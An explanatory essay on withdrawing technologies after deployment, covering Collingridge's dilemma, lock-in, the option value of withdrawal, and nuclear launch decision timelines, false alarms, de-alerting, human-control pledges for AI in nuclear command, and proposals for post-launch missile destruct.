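# Can Powerful Technologies Be Withdrawn After Deployment?

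## What does it mean to withdraw a technology, and why does it get harder with time?

Withdrawing a technology means ending its use after people have begun to rely on it. A company may pull a single faulty product, or a government may close a whole industry over thirty years. Success depends heavily on what designers and lawmakers put in place before anyone wanted a withdrawal. Nuclear forces are a simple example. A bomber and a ballistic missile may carry similar warheads and launch because of the same false alarm, but a commander can recall only the bomber before it reaches its target.

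The same question now arises for software. Social media companies run systems that pick posts and videos by predicting what will keep people watching. AI companies have released models to the public, some as files that anyone can download and keep. People who call for such systems to be "switched off" usually don't distinguish between four different acts.

### Stopping, recalling, phasing out, undoing

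Stopping a system means ending its operation. When operators shut down a nuclear reactor, the chain reaction ends within seconds, but other reactors of the same design keep running and the spent fuel stays dangerous for thousands of years. A recall takes back or disables copies that other people already have. A car maker that recalls a model with faulty brakes may get every car back, but it then repairs them and returns them to the road. People keep driving, the model stays in production, and the recall does not undo injuries from earlier crashes.

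A phase-out ends the production and use of a whole technology, usually over years. Britain banned the last new uses of asbestos in 1999, but asbestos remained in existing walls and ceilings, and its fibres remained in people's lungs. Undoing a technology's effects is a separate task, and it can succeed while the technology is still in use. For example, crews can clean spilled oil off a beach while tankers of the same type keep operating.

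A promise to "switch off" a system is therefore hard to judge until somebody says which of these acts it covers. A company that shuts down its servers has stopped its service, but it has not recalled the copies its customers saved. A withdrawal path is the combination of technical means, legal authority and a substitute that allows people to stop, recall or phase out a technology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

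The best-known account of why withdrawal gets harder comes from the British scholar David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. In Collingridge's words, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen". Once they know, change is slow and costly. Writers on AI still use this argument. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) applies it to AI in critical infrastructure, where people may recognise a problem only after it has done significant harm. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) combines it with the "pacing problem", the inability of legal institutions to keep up with technical change.

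Croy (1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car, in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the car and how it was used, but nobody could foresee the air pollution or the problems with lead in petrol. Today those problems are well known, but the car is very hard to change.

Because Collingridge thought early prediction was hopeless, he concentrated on keeping later changes inexpensive. He called a decision "corrigible" when people can discover a mistake quickly, the mistake costs little, and they can correct it at small expense. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, explain that this favours many small units over a few large ones, and low fixed costs when the cost of correction is unpredictable. It also favours technologies whose payoff changes little if the choice turns out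 wrong. A country can close ten of its two hundred small power plants, for example, but has no comparable option if it relies on three giant stations. The drawback of small units is the loss of economies of scale, which can be substantial. Liebert and Schmidt (2010), in *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, warn that taking Collingridge's criteria seriously could stop the development of new technologies altogether.

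The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* tests the dilemma against some forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds it overstated. Its main argument is that regulators often need not wait for decades of use to understand a new technology's harms, because the harms often arise through an old and well-understood mechanism. A novel engine, for example, still burns fuel and emits gases that chemists can measure. Control can also be strong when the risks are poorly understood. Only a few organisations run nuclear plants, they are technically competent, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety in principle. In the early 1970s, when some biologists feared what the first gene-splicing experiments might release, a moratorium held back the research while experts assessed the danger.

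This serious criticism makes the dilemma a tendency rather than a law, but the article concedes that it has limits. Regulation that catches up late works only if the delay causes no irreversible harm, and a few decades without a catastrophe cannot prove that the risk of a rare one is under control. The article also identifies three situations in which regulators struggle most. One is when harm comes through a mechanism nobody had identified, as when chemists discovered in the 1970s that widely used refrigerant gases destroy ozone. The others are when harm depends on how people behave around the technology, as with smartphones and social media, and when one loose label, such as "artificial intelligence", covers many different things.

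Croy objects to Collingridge's remedy of keeping technologies correctable. Correctability costs money, and if nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution from cars, nobody could say how much it was worth paying for the ability to correct it. A developer cannot spend the whole budget on detecting and fixing errors, so it has to estimate how likely and how severe they are, and Collingridge had ruled such estimates out. Croy more modestly recommends keeping at least some correctable options among those under development.

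### How a technology becomes entrenched

Entrenchment starts with sunk costs. Suppose a plant costs 100 to build and 5 a year to run, while a cleaner design costs 80 to build and 4 a year to run. Over ten years the cleaner design is cheaper, at 120 against 150. But once the owners have built the dirtier plant, they can't recover the 100. Running it for the decade costs another 50 and replacing it costs 120, so keeping it is cheaper. According to Genus and Stirling, Collingridge found this effect strongest in projects with long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure. His cases included high-rise housing and the US space shuttle.

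Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, Arthur (1983) imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may pick either side of the road. Early drivers choose haphazardly, but once one side gets well ahead, everyone joins it. After that, paying individual drivers a small amount to switch would achieve nothing.

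His formal model has two kinds of buyers, one initially preferring technology A and the other technology B, who arrive in random order. Each purchase of a technology makes it more valuable to later buyers. Suppose the buyers who initially prefer B rate it 10 points above A, and each earlier purchase adds 1 point. If chance gives A a lead of 11 buyers, even the buyers who initially preferred B start choosing A, and from then on everyone does. A subsidy of 2 points would win them back to B at first, but a thousand buyers later it would take more than 1,000. This effect is called lock-in, and it is why the published version, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989), concludes that standard taxes and subsidies do not easily change the outcome.

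The standard historical case is the typewriter keyboard. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traces the layout to an attempt to stop the type bars of an 1870s machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 such machines, and rival designs that didn't need the layout were already on sale. But typists learned touch typing on QWERTY, employers bought the machines that typists knew, and new typists learned the layout that employers had bought. By the mid-1890s a manufacturer could change its keyboard cheaply, while a trained typist could not easily change her habits, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists. David adds that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, the cost of retraining typists on the rival Dvorak layout was recovered after ten days of full-time work.

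Kay (2013), in *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY*, finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants met their users' needs very efficiently. This weakens the claim that the wrong keyboard won through market failure. QWERTY can still be an example of lock-in, though, because an efficient standard can be just as hard to leave.

A technology is harder to withdraw when other things depend on it, because they have to change too. The encyclopedia article *Path Dependence* describes how new railways nearly always adopted the track gauge of the lines they joined, even when their engineers favoured another. A railway that later wanted to change gauge had to pay to convert its own track and persuade its neighbours to convert theirs. Sometimes a technology also creates the demand that appears to justify it. In what Collingridge called the "hedging circle", planners forecast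 generous growth in electricity use and build for it, customers use more because supply is plentiful, and the forecast comes true.

By this stage the technology has defenders. *Social Control of Technological Risks* notes that the benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while the harms are delayed and fall on the public at large. Owners, workers and customers therefore have strong reasons to organise, and the people harmed may not know it yet. Expert opinion can also favour the technology. Genus and Stirling describe how the findings of Kehoe, the leading authority on environmental lead in the 1930s, came to set a mistaken limit for safe exposure. Such an error can last a long time when a few people dominate a field and large organisations pay for much of its research.

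Knowledge is the hardest thing to withdraw. Arthur notes that using a technology produces knowledge, as when supersonic aircraft improved rapidly once real designs had flown. A government can close factories, compensate owners and retrain workers, but it cannot make engineers forget what they know. After South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons around 1990, their builders still knew how to make them. Practical skill fades without practice, so a phase-out can at least make bringing a technology back slower and more expensive. A complete digital copy, however, works as well after ten years in storage as it did on the first day.

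### What is the ability to withdraw worth?

Croy's question about how much to give up for correctability has an answer in economics, if someone can put rough numbers on the risk. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied irreversible development, such as when a government builds on wild land instead of leaving it and deciding later. Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. Both showed that ordinary cost-benefit analysis leaves out one loss from an irreversible step, the chance to use information that arrives later. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, calls the missing quantity "quasi-option value" and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

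*Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) gives the simplest statement of the value of learning the facts before choosing. It is the average result when people choose after learning the facts, minus the best average result they can get by choosing now. This value is never negative, because people can always ignore what they learn, and it can be positive even for someone indifferent to risk.

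A withdrawal path keeps a choice open in the same way, except that it does so after release. Suppose a technology will prove to be worth +100 with probability 0.7 or −150 with probability 0.3, and nobody can tell which until it is in use. If release is final, its expected value is

0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 150 = 25.

Now suppose that people can withdraw the technology, if it proves bad, at a total cost of 20. The bad case then costs 20 instead of 150, and the expected value is

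0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20 = 64.

The path is worth the difference, 39, even though there is a 70 percent chance that nobody will ever use it. Multiplying the chance of the bad case by what withdrawal saves gives the same figure: 0.3 × (150 − 20) = 39. Croy's point still applies, because someone who doesn't know whether the chance is 0.3 or 0.003 can't tell whether the path is worth 39 or 0.39.

The path also has to work. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies adopt AI, cites a warning from the management literature that a later decision counts as an option only if the right to make it is credible and the possible loss has a limit. If an attempt to withdraw has only an even chance of success, the path in the example is worth at most 19.5.

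So far we have made the favorable assumption that harm begins only after the facts are known. Suppose instead that the 150 of harm builds up evenly over ten years, at 15 a year, and that the stop takes effect only after some delay. The stop cannot undo harm that has already happened, so each unit of that harm lowers the path's value by 0.3.

| Stop takes effect after | Harm already done | Expected value of release | Value of the path |
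|---|---|---|---|
| no delay | 0 | 64 | 39 |
| 2 years | 30 | 55 | 30 |
| 4 years | 60 | 46 | 21 |
| 6 years | 90 | 37 | 12 |
| 8 years | 120 | 28 | 3 |
| 8 years 8 months | 130 | 25 | 0 |

Entrenchment makes this worse because the cost of withdrawal rises during the same years. If it has risen from 20 to 60 by the end of the sixth year, withdrawing then costs as much as the remaining 60 of harm it prevents. The path therefore loses all its value more than two years earlier than in the table.

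### Learning before release, or only through it

Suppose instead that people can learn whether the technology is good before releasing it, through laboratory tests, for example. They then release it only if it is good, for an expected value of 0.7 × 100 = 70. Knowing in advance adds 45 (70 − 25) if the technology can't be withdrawn, but only 6 (70 − 64) if it can be withdrawn immediately, so testing and withdrawal are partial substitutes. If testing delays the benefits and reduces the gain by a tenth, testing first yields 63. That is slightly worse than releasing with immediate withdrawal available, better than releasing when withdrawal takes two years, and far better than releasing with no way to withdraw.

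Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, distinguish independent learning, where the facts can be learned without taking an irreversible step, from dependent learning, where only the step itself can reveal them. The case for holding back is strongest under independent learning, while dependent learning strengthens the case for taking at least a small step. They thought independent learning was more common for environmental harm, since a biologist can study a forest without felling it. They also repeated the 1974 paper's caution that irreversibility is a cost to weigh against the benefits and does not by itself rule out a step.

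Economists writing about AI have split along this line. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models a society that learns about a possible disaster simply as time passes. Each sector of the economy should adopt the new technology only when the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss. That loss is the yearly chance of disaster, times the chance that the sector cannot switch back, times what it would then lose. If every sector could always switch back, the expected loss would be zero and the model would give no reason for caution. The paper's example of a step that may be irreversible is the use of language models in secondary schools, which teachers might be unable to roll back even after it became clear that students were learning less.

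They also find that private firms adopt too fast when they bear only part of the damage, and the same reasoning applies to withdrawal. In the worked example, a firm that bore a tenth of the 150 would lose 15 by carrying on and 20 by withdrawing, so it would carry on.

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes the opposite, that harm can be discovered only through use, and more readily with wider use. Rapid adoption can then be the best policy because it reveals problems sooner, and being able to withdraw the technology can justify a release that would otherwise be too risky. Suppose the model's two periods each bring a benefit of 1, the damage is 2 if the technology is harmful, and the second period is discounted by a factor of 0.9. Full adoption at the start is then best up to a probability of harm of about 66 percent if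 adoption is reversible, but only up to about 34 percent if it is not.

How much a small trial helps depends on how the harm appears. In the worked example with no withdrawal path, the technology could be released to a tenth of its users first. If that is enough to reveal whether it is harmful, the loss in the bad case falls from 150 to 15 and the plan is worth 65.5, more than full release with a withdrawal path. But if, as in Gans's model, a trial with a tenth of the users has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing the harm, a bad technology passes its trial nine times out of ten and goes to everyone. The plan is then worth about 29, barely more than the 25 from releasing it to everyone at once.

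## At which points can a nuclear strike still be called off?

For most technologies, people have years to decide whether to commit or wait and learn more, but a president who hears that nuclear missiles are on the way has minutes to decide whether to fire back. Each minute brings better evidence about whether the attack is real, and explosions would confirm it, but by then the attack might have destroyed the missiles the president wanted to fire. People can call off a strike only before its point of no return, the moment after which no available action can prevent the effect. That moment depends on the weapon and on nuclear command and control, meaning the people, procedures, warning sensors and communications through which a state orders or withholds the use of nuclear weapons.

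### From warning to detonation

A long-range missile takes 30 to 35 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. *Fractional Orbital Bombardment Systems* (Wright and Fetter, 2026) describes what US officials would do in that time, and *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) describes the steps after a decision. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, became a leading critic of rapid-launch plans. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air and missile warning command, and Strategic Command, which runs the US nuclear forces, carry out most of the tasks in the early minutes.

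| Minutes after enemy launch | What happens | What could still prevent a US launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Satellites detect the hot exhaust of the rockets | A sensor check exposes a fault |
| 1–4 | Warning crews work out the launch site, rocket type and path | Crews recognise a test or a space launch |
| 4 | NORAD and Strategic Command report their confidence in the threat | The crews report no confidence |
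| 4–9 | Staff alert the president and telephone the advisers | New data contradict the warning |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president | Advisers argue against a launch |
| 10 | Radars detect the warheads | Radars find nothing |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | The president decides to wait |
| After a decision | Authentication, transmission and launch | The codes fail to match, or a countermanding order arrives in time |
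| 30 | Warheads detonate | |

The president's seven minutes to decide end well before the warheads arrive because launching missiles also takes time. Checking the president's identity takes seconds, and preparing and sending the order takes a couple of minutes. The crews in the underground launch centres then need just over a minute. In 1975 the RAND research institute estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a presidential decision. If the president decided at minute 17, the missiles would be clear of the incoming warheads by about minute 24.

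Blair estimates the time for deliberation at six minutes or less, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* puts it at twelve at most. All of these estimates are for a missile launched from the other side of the world. A missile launched from a submarine near the coast could land in 15 minutes. Wright and Fetter also examine a weapon that enters a low partial orbit and drops out over the target. It would land after about 20 minutes, and the time between alerting the president and detonation would fall from roughly 20 minutes to 10.

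Under current doctrine, the United States can launch its silo missiles on warning only if satellites and radars both detect the attack, a requirement the military calls "dual phenomenology". The two sensors rely on different physics: satellites detect infrared light from rocket engines, while radars bounce radio waves off the warheads. Sunlight might trigger a false alarm from a satellite, but it would not produce a radar echo. The requirement delays a launch decision, because the radars cannot detect the attack until about minute 10, or minute 15 for the orbital weapon. It also leaves some doubt, since neither sensor can show whether a warhead is nuclear.

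### Who can say no

In the United States only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and nobody else has to agree. The defence secretary does not confirm the order and advises only if the president asks. According to Blair, in several exercises and real alerts the advisers never joined the call, which left the president alone with the head of Strategic Command.

Once the president chooses an option, the Pentagon's war room checks a code from a card that the president carries. It then sends an order shorter than a tweet directly to the launch crews. The order gives the war plan, the starting time, a code to unlock the weapons, and another code that must match one in the crews' safe. These codes prove only that the order is genuine, not that it is sensible.

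In 2017 the head of Strategic Command and a former head said publicly that officers would refuse an illegal order. Blair doubted that this offered much protection, because the order reaches senior commanders at the same moment as the crews and a command to stop "would almost certainly arrive too late". He made an exception for cases where Strategic Command is standing in for the war room and could withhold the order. As another check, submarines would surface to confirm an order that came without any earlier rise in alert.

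Proposed reforms mostly concern first use, when there is usually more time. One bill would forbid the president to use nuclear weapons first unless Congress had declared war and specifically authorised the strike. Another proposal would have the defence secretary confirm that the order came from the president and the attorney general certify that it was legal. Neither would give a president more time to check a warning of incoming missiles. Blair worried that the bill might constrain the president if an enemy strike looked imminent, and that Congress might take too long to approve a strike. He considered the certification proposal among the strongest for adding people to the chain of command, but thought no single reform would be enough.

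### Bombers, missiles and a torpedo

Bombers are the easiest weapons to call off. Under a US Air Force procedure called "positive control", crews could take off on warning and fly towards their targets, but they had to turn back unless they received a further order to attack. A communications failure would therefore have stopped the strike.

A study by National Security Council staff from the "missile gap" years around 1960, reproduced by the research group National Security Archive (2019), counted recall as an important advantage of bombers. It called it "questionable" whether US doctrine would allow anyone to launch "irrecallable" missiles on warning alone.

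| Weapon | Time from order to release | Last chance to call it off |
|---|---|---|
| Bomber with gravity bombs | About 8 hours' flight, if already loaded | Until the crew drops the bombs |
| Bomber with cruise missiles | About 8 hours' flight, if already loaded | Until the crew fires the missiles, possibly outside the target country |
| Silo missile | Under 5 minutes | Until the engine ignites |
| Submarine missile | About 15 minutes | Until each missile leaves its tube |
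| Poseidon torpedo (Russia) | Not public | Not publicly known |

US bombers do not normally carry nuclear weapons in peacetime, and loading them takes 12 to 24 hours. A submarine fires its missiles one at a time, about 15 seconds apart, so an order to stop that arrived halfway through could in principle prevent the remaining launches. US nuclear missiles can't be called back or retargeted after launch, and they have no self-destruct mechanism.

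However long a weapon takes to reach its target, it can be recalled only if an order can reach it. Russia's Poseidon, which President Putin announced in 2018, is a nuclear-powered torpedo with intercontinental range. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, it would need more than three days to cross 8,000 kilometres. A government would have time to change its mind, but its order might not get through, because most radio signals barely penetrate seawater. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, warn that uncrewed nuclear delivery systems could slip out of control or be hacked. A bomber, by contrast, has a crew that can question an order or notice that something is wrong.

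### Always and never

Nuclear forces have to meet two conflicting demands. The weapons must always work when the president orders their use, even during an attack, and they must never go off otherwise. Brown and Lewis, in *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, credit Peter Stein and Peter Feaver with naming this the "always/never dilemma."

A permissive action link is an electronic lock that prevents anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without the right code, so a thief or a rebellious crew gains little from having the weapon. According to Blair, US bombers got coded locks in 1970, silo missiles in 1977 and submarines only in 1997. Senior military command centres, not the president, hold the unlock codes.

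Locks work best against unauthorised launches, which nobody with authority ordered. The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes these from accidental launches, which a system error causes, and mistaken launches, which the president orders because of a false warning. Other safety devices have to prevent accidents. When a bomber broke up over North Carolina in 1961, two bombs fell to the ground and several safety devices failed. Robert McNamara, then defence secretary, said that only "the failure of two wires to cross" had averted an explosion. Locks don't stop a mistaken launch, because the president has given the order and all the codes match.

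The locks also make it harder to guarantee that missiles can always be launched when ordered. If an attack destroyed every centre that held the codes, even working missiles could not be launched. The United States therefore gives codes to alternate centres and to a command aircraft that stands ready to take off. Each spare set of codes makes retaliation more certain, but it also adds a place where a false order could originate. From Eisenhower to Reagan, presidents also gave commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons in some circumstances, and the government cut this back only at the end of the Cold War.

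### The pull of launch on warning

Launch on warning means launching missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. The preferred term in US doctrine is "launch under attack". The option is tempting for missiles in silos because silos don't move and an enemy knows where they are, so a president who waits may lose hundreds of missiles. But launching on warning may start a nuclear war over a computer fault.

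The ability to launch on warning grew as sensors improved. Radars in the early 1960s gave about 15 minutes' warning, and satellites added more in the early 1970s. By 1979 the US war plan included a launch-under-attack option. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, supported it because, with it, an attacker could no longer count on hitting silos that still held missiles. William Odom, a White House military aide, wanted it cancelled. He argued that the warning systems were "just not good enough" and that the US missiles would strike empty Soviet silos. The government kept the option, and a directive under President Reagan said that the United States did not rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but that Soviet planners should remain very unsure of how it would respond.

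Launching under attack is formally only an option, but it can be hard for a president to refuse. General Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces in the early 1990s, described "a system structured to drive the president invariably toward" it. Officers call this "jamming" the president. Blair wrote that the briefing could shrink to 30 seconds in some high-threat situations. The president can still refuse, but everyone else on the call has practised a procedure that ends with the president approving a launch.

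### Perimeter

Soviet leaders worried that an attack might kill them before they could order a response, so they developed Perimeter, which Western writers often call "Dead Hand". Brown and Lewis, who draw on David Hoffman's history of the period, report that the Soviet Union approved its development in 1974 and deployed it in 1985. Perimeter used rockets that carried radio equipment instead of warheads. They would launch from hardened silos and broadcast a launch order in flight to the surviving missiles.

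How much of Perimeter was automatic is less certain. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), once someone had switched the system on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it found one, it checked for a working link to the leadership. If the link was dead, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. The paper cites Perimeter as a precedent for automated launch, although in its description a person still made the final decision. The National Security Archive warns that Soviet nuclear strategy is "largely undocumented", so there is little public evidence about the exact conditions for transferring authority or the officer's orders. There is also little about the system's present form.

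A system that ensures retaliation even if a country's leaders die could make waiting safer, because it gives them less reason to launch on a doubtful warning. But a broken communications link could trigger the system while the leaders are still alive, when nobody with the authority to stop it could be reached.

Some leaders might even want a threat they can't withdraw. In survey experiments with British members of Parliament and members of the public, Schwartz and Horowitz used a fictional Russian invasion of Estonia to test whether a nuclear threat was more credible or effective when a machine would carry it out. They found some evidence that it was, though the results weren't consistent across the studies. The reasoning is that fear won't stop a machine from carrying out the threat. In 2019, Horowitz and different co-authors had argued that states would be most tempted to automate when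 they feared losing their ability to strike back, which was the fear behind Perimeter.

### Four false alarms

On 9 November 1979, NORAD computers showed a large Soviet attack. Bomber crews prepared for take-off, at least ten fighters launched, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. After six minutes, the radar sites reported no attack. A technician had put a training tape with a simulated attack into a live computer. The radars helped because officers could check the warning against data that the tape had not corrupted.

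On 3 June 1980 the warning displays again showed a large attack, and bomber crews started their engines. Officials suspended the alert when the systems produced no further evidence of an attack. The Defense Department later blamed a failed computer chip, which caused at least one more false alarm before engineers found it. Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, told Blair about a night-time call reporting first 220 and then 2,200 missiles. He was about to ring the president when another call cancelled the warning. Blair dates this to 1979 but blames a faulty chip, which was the cause in 1980, so it isn't clear which alarm Brzezinski was remembering.

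The Soviet alarm of 26 September 1983 had fewer safeguards. A satellite reported five US missiles at a time of high tension, weeks after Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner. The satellite seemed to be working properly, and procedure required the duty officer to report an attack. He had only minutes to decide. He thought it unlikely that the United States would start a war with five missiles, so he told his superiors that the alarm was false, although he did not yet know this. Investigators later found that sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had set off the alarm.

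In January 1995 Russian radars correctly detected a rocket rising from the coast of Norway, at a speed and height resembling those of a US submarine missile. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) recounts how the separating stages looked like several missiles, and how officials activated President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" in an emergency for the first time. After about eight minutes, a few minutes before the deadline for a response, officers established that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia about the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the radar crews.

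During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, US bomber crews could start their engines because they could switch them off again. Silo missiles had no similar intermediate step. Luck also mattered, because relations between Washington and Moscow were fairly calm in 1979 and 1995, which made officials readier to doubt the warnings. Crews could also be punished for checking carefully. In two US false alarms, superiors relieved warning crews who had reportedly taken eight minutes to sort out confusing data.

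These cases don't show how likely a mistaken launch is. Every known alarm ended safely, and usually only one or two things had gone wrong. But governments keep such incidents secret, and official confidence can be badly misplaced. The Union of Concerned Scientists cites the space shuttle programme, which lost two crews in 135 flights although NASA managers put the chance of disaster at about 1 in 100,000 per flight.

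### Taking missiles off alert

"De-alerting" a missile means physically changing it so that nobody can launch it within minutes. The simplest method for US silos uses a safety switch, already there to protect maintenance workers, that opens a circuit so a launch command can't ignite the engine. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 older missiles off alert, and crews used this switch to disable them within two days. He also took the bombers off alert. A week later Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles. Slower methods include piling soil on the silo lids, removing guidance units and storing the warheads elsewhere.

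Supporters argue that this would give leaders hours or days to find out whether a warning was real. They say the United States would lose little, because an enemy can't find American submarines at sea and so can't prevent retaliation.

Critics reply that missiles taken off alert may have to go back on alert during a crisis. Suppose each side needs 12 hours to restore its missiles, and one starts two hours before the other. It would then have missiles ready for two hours while the other side's were still disabled. The side that started later would fear an attack, and the other might be tempted to launch one. For this reason the US Nuclear Posture Review of 2010 rejected lower alert rates, although Barack Obama had promised as a candidate to work with Russia on taking missiles off "hair-trigger alert".

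The Union of Concerned Scientists answers that nobody would need to race to put missiles back on alert if the US war plan no longer included launching under attack. The missiles would stay off alert in a crisis, when a mistake is most likely. That seems right for US deterrence, but Russia would also have to believe that the missiles were off alert. If they were disabled by a switch inside each silo, Russia could not easily check, because a satellite can't see the switch. Removing the warheads is much easier to verify, but putting them back takes weeks, so whichever side started first would have a longer and more dangerous head start.

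Russia may also find the offer harder to accept. In 1997 Blair and his co-authors found that Russia usually kept only two of its 26 missile submarines at sea, so it depended more on missiles that a first strike could destroy. Brown and Lewis suggest changing the orders before the hardware. The president would tell the military to plan and practise for retaliation that comes days after an attack. The submarines would stay on alert, but their purpose would be to give the president time to establish what had happened.

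### Alert postures and pledges today

Little of this has become policy. The United States still keeps the option of launching its silo missiles on warning, and remarks by Putin in October 2018 strongly suggest that Russia has a similar posture. The Union of Concerned Scientists counted roughly 900 warheads on missiles ready to launch in each country around 2016. Britain and France kept theirs at lower readiness, while China, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan stored warheads apart from the missiles. Chinese officers had already begun to argue for an alert force. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026 (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*).

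Governments have been more willing to promise that a human will make the decision. The issue has become pressing because the United States is modernising its command system and because early-warning systems already detect and track missiles semi-automatically, as Agahi (2026) explains in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*. According to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty have endorsed human control in some form, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. In May 2026 the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for carrying out presidential decisions to "initiate or terminate" nuclear use.

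Commitments to human control of nuclear use vary in wording, and nobody has agreed on what they require. In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on human control, but GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment* reported that China did not sign. Two months later, Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed the principle. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* calls their statement encouraging but notes that it did not define the commitment. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds that the terms "human control" and "human in the loop" are also unclear more generally.

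In December 2025 the UN General Assembly tried to go further by passing a non-binding resolution that demanded human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and no nuclear-armed state voted in favor. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) reports that the United States, Britain and France objected that the text ignored AI's possible benefits, while Russia wanted the nuclear powers to discuss the matter among themselves first. At talks in Geneva in 2026, many participants again insisted on human decisions, but *UN Members Discuss AI Military Domain* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports no consensus on what to do about military AI.

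In a September 2026 editorial, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, the Arms Control Association proposed a formal commitment to human control, ideally in a binding agreement. Such a commitment would rule out a fully automatic launch, but the president would still have no more than seven minutes, and a person who has no time to question a machine's assessment may simply approve it. AI could leave more time to think by sorting warning data faster, but it could also mislead, because real nuclear attacks provide almost no data on which to train or test it. The Association also proposed technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that would block AI-enabled steps towards nuclear escalation, and asked the nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation. Only this last proposal would give a president more time to find out whether a warning was false.

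## Could a launched nuclear missile be made to abort?

When the United States test-fires a missile, a range safety officer stands ready to blow it up by remote control if it strays. After the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, such an officer destroyed its two boosters, which were still flying. Missiles that carry live nuclear warheads have no remote-destruct device. Frankel (1990) found this odd in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, because the United States had promised the Soviet Union something very like an abort.

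The United States and the Soviet Union made this promise in the 1971 Accidents Agreement. Article 2 says that if an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident could detonate a nuclear weapon and start a war, the country that owns the weapon must immediately make every effort to "render harmless or destroy such weapon" before it does damage. Frankel, a physicist, pointed out that once a missile has left its silo, only a remote command could do this. The agreement doesn't specify a device, so a government could argue that it complies even if it has no way to stop its missile. But Gerard Smith, the chief US negotiator, later wrote that the agreement called for "every feasible effort". Frankel searched Air Force and contractor archives and asked former officials, including two defence secretaries, but found no official study of using such a command.

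Nuclear missiles lack what engineers call a post-launch destruct, a system that destroys or disarms a missile in flight when it receives a coded signal. It would move a silo-based missile's point of no return from engine ignition to shortly before the warhead re-enters the atmosphere, more than 20 minutes later.

### Detecting, deciding and sending the signal

Before a country can abort a missile, it has to detect the launch, which can be difficult if a rogue crew is responsible. For silo missiles, Frankel proposed sensors near each silo or a radar at the missile field. The satellites that watch for foreign launches could also detect domestic ones, including launches from submarines. Cruise missiles give off too little heat for satellites to detect, so each would carry a small transmitter to signal its launch. Because these missiles fly for hours, the transmitter could delay its signal to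 avoid revealing the position of the ship that fired the missile.

The president would hold the power to destroy a launched missile as well as the power to launch it, because only a person with launch authority can say which launches are unauthorised. At lower levels, different people would have to launch missiles and destroy them, since a rogue crew could otherwise decline to abort its own launch. If launch authority passed to another commander in a crisis, the authority to destroy would pass with it.

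The signal would normally travel by satellite, because the curve of the Earth would block a direct signal from a ground transmitter in the country that launched the missile. Two or three satellites in geosynchronous orbit, where each stays above the same region of the Earth, would cover most flight paths. To calculate how powerful their transmitters would have to be, Frankel assumed 50 different codes of 32 bits, each sent six times, for a total of 9,600 bits. He also assumed that the satellite would transmit for only one minute in total during a ten-minute broadcast, which requires a rate of 160 bits a second.

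A receiver working at that rate picks up about 6.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ watts of background noise, and he wanted a signal 100 times stronger. The satellite's dish would concentrate its beam 158-fold towards the Earth. The warhead's antenna, which had to work from any direction, would collect as much power as a surface of about 0.0008 square metres. At a distance R of 42,000 kilometres, the transmitter therefore needs

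4πR² × (6.6 × 10⁻¹⁷) ÷ (158 × 0.0008) ≈ 12 watts.

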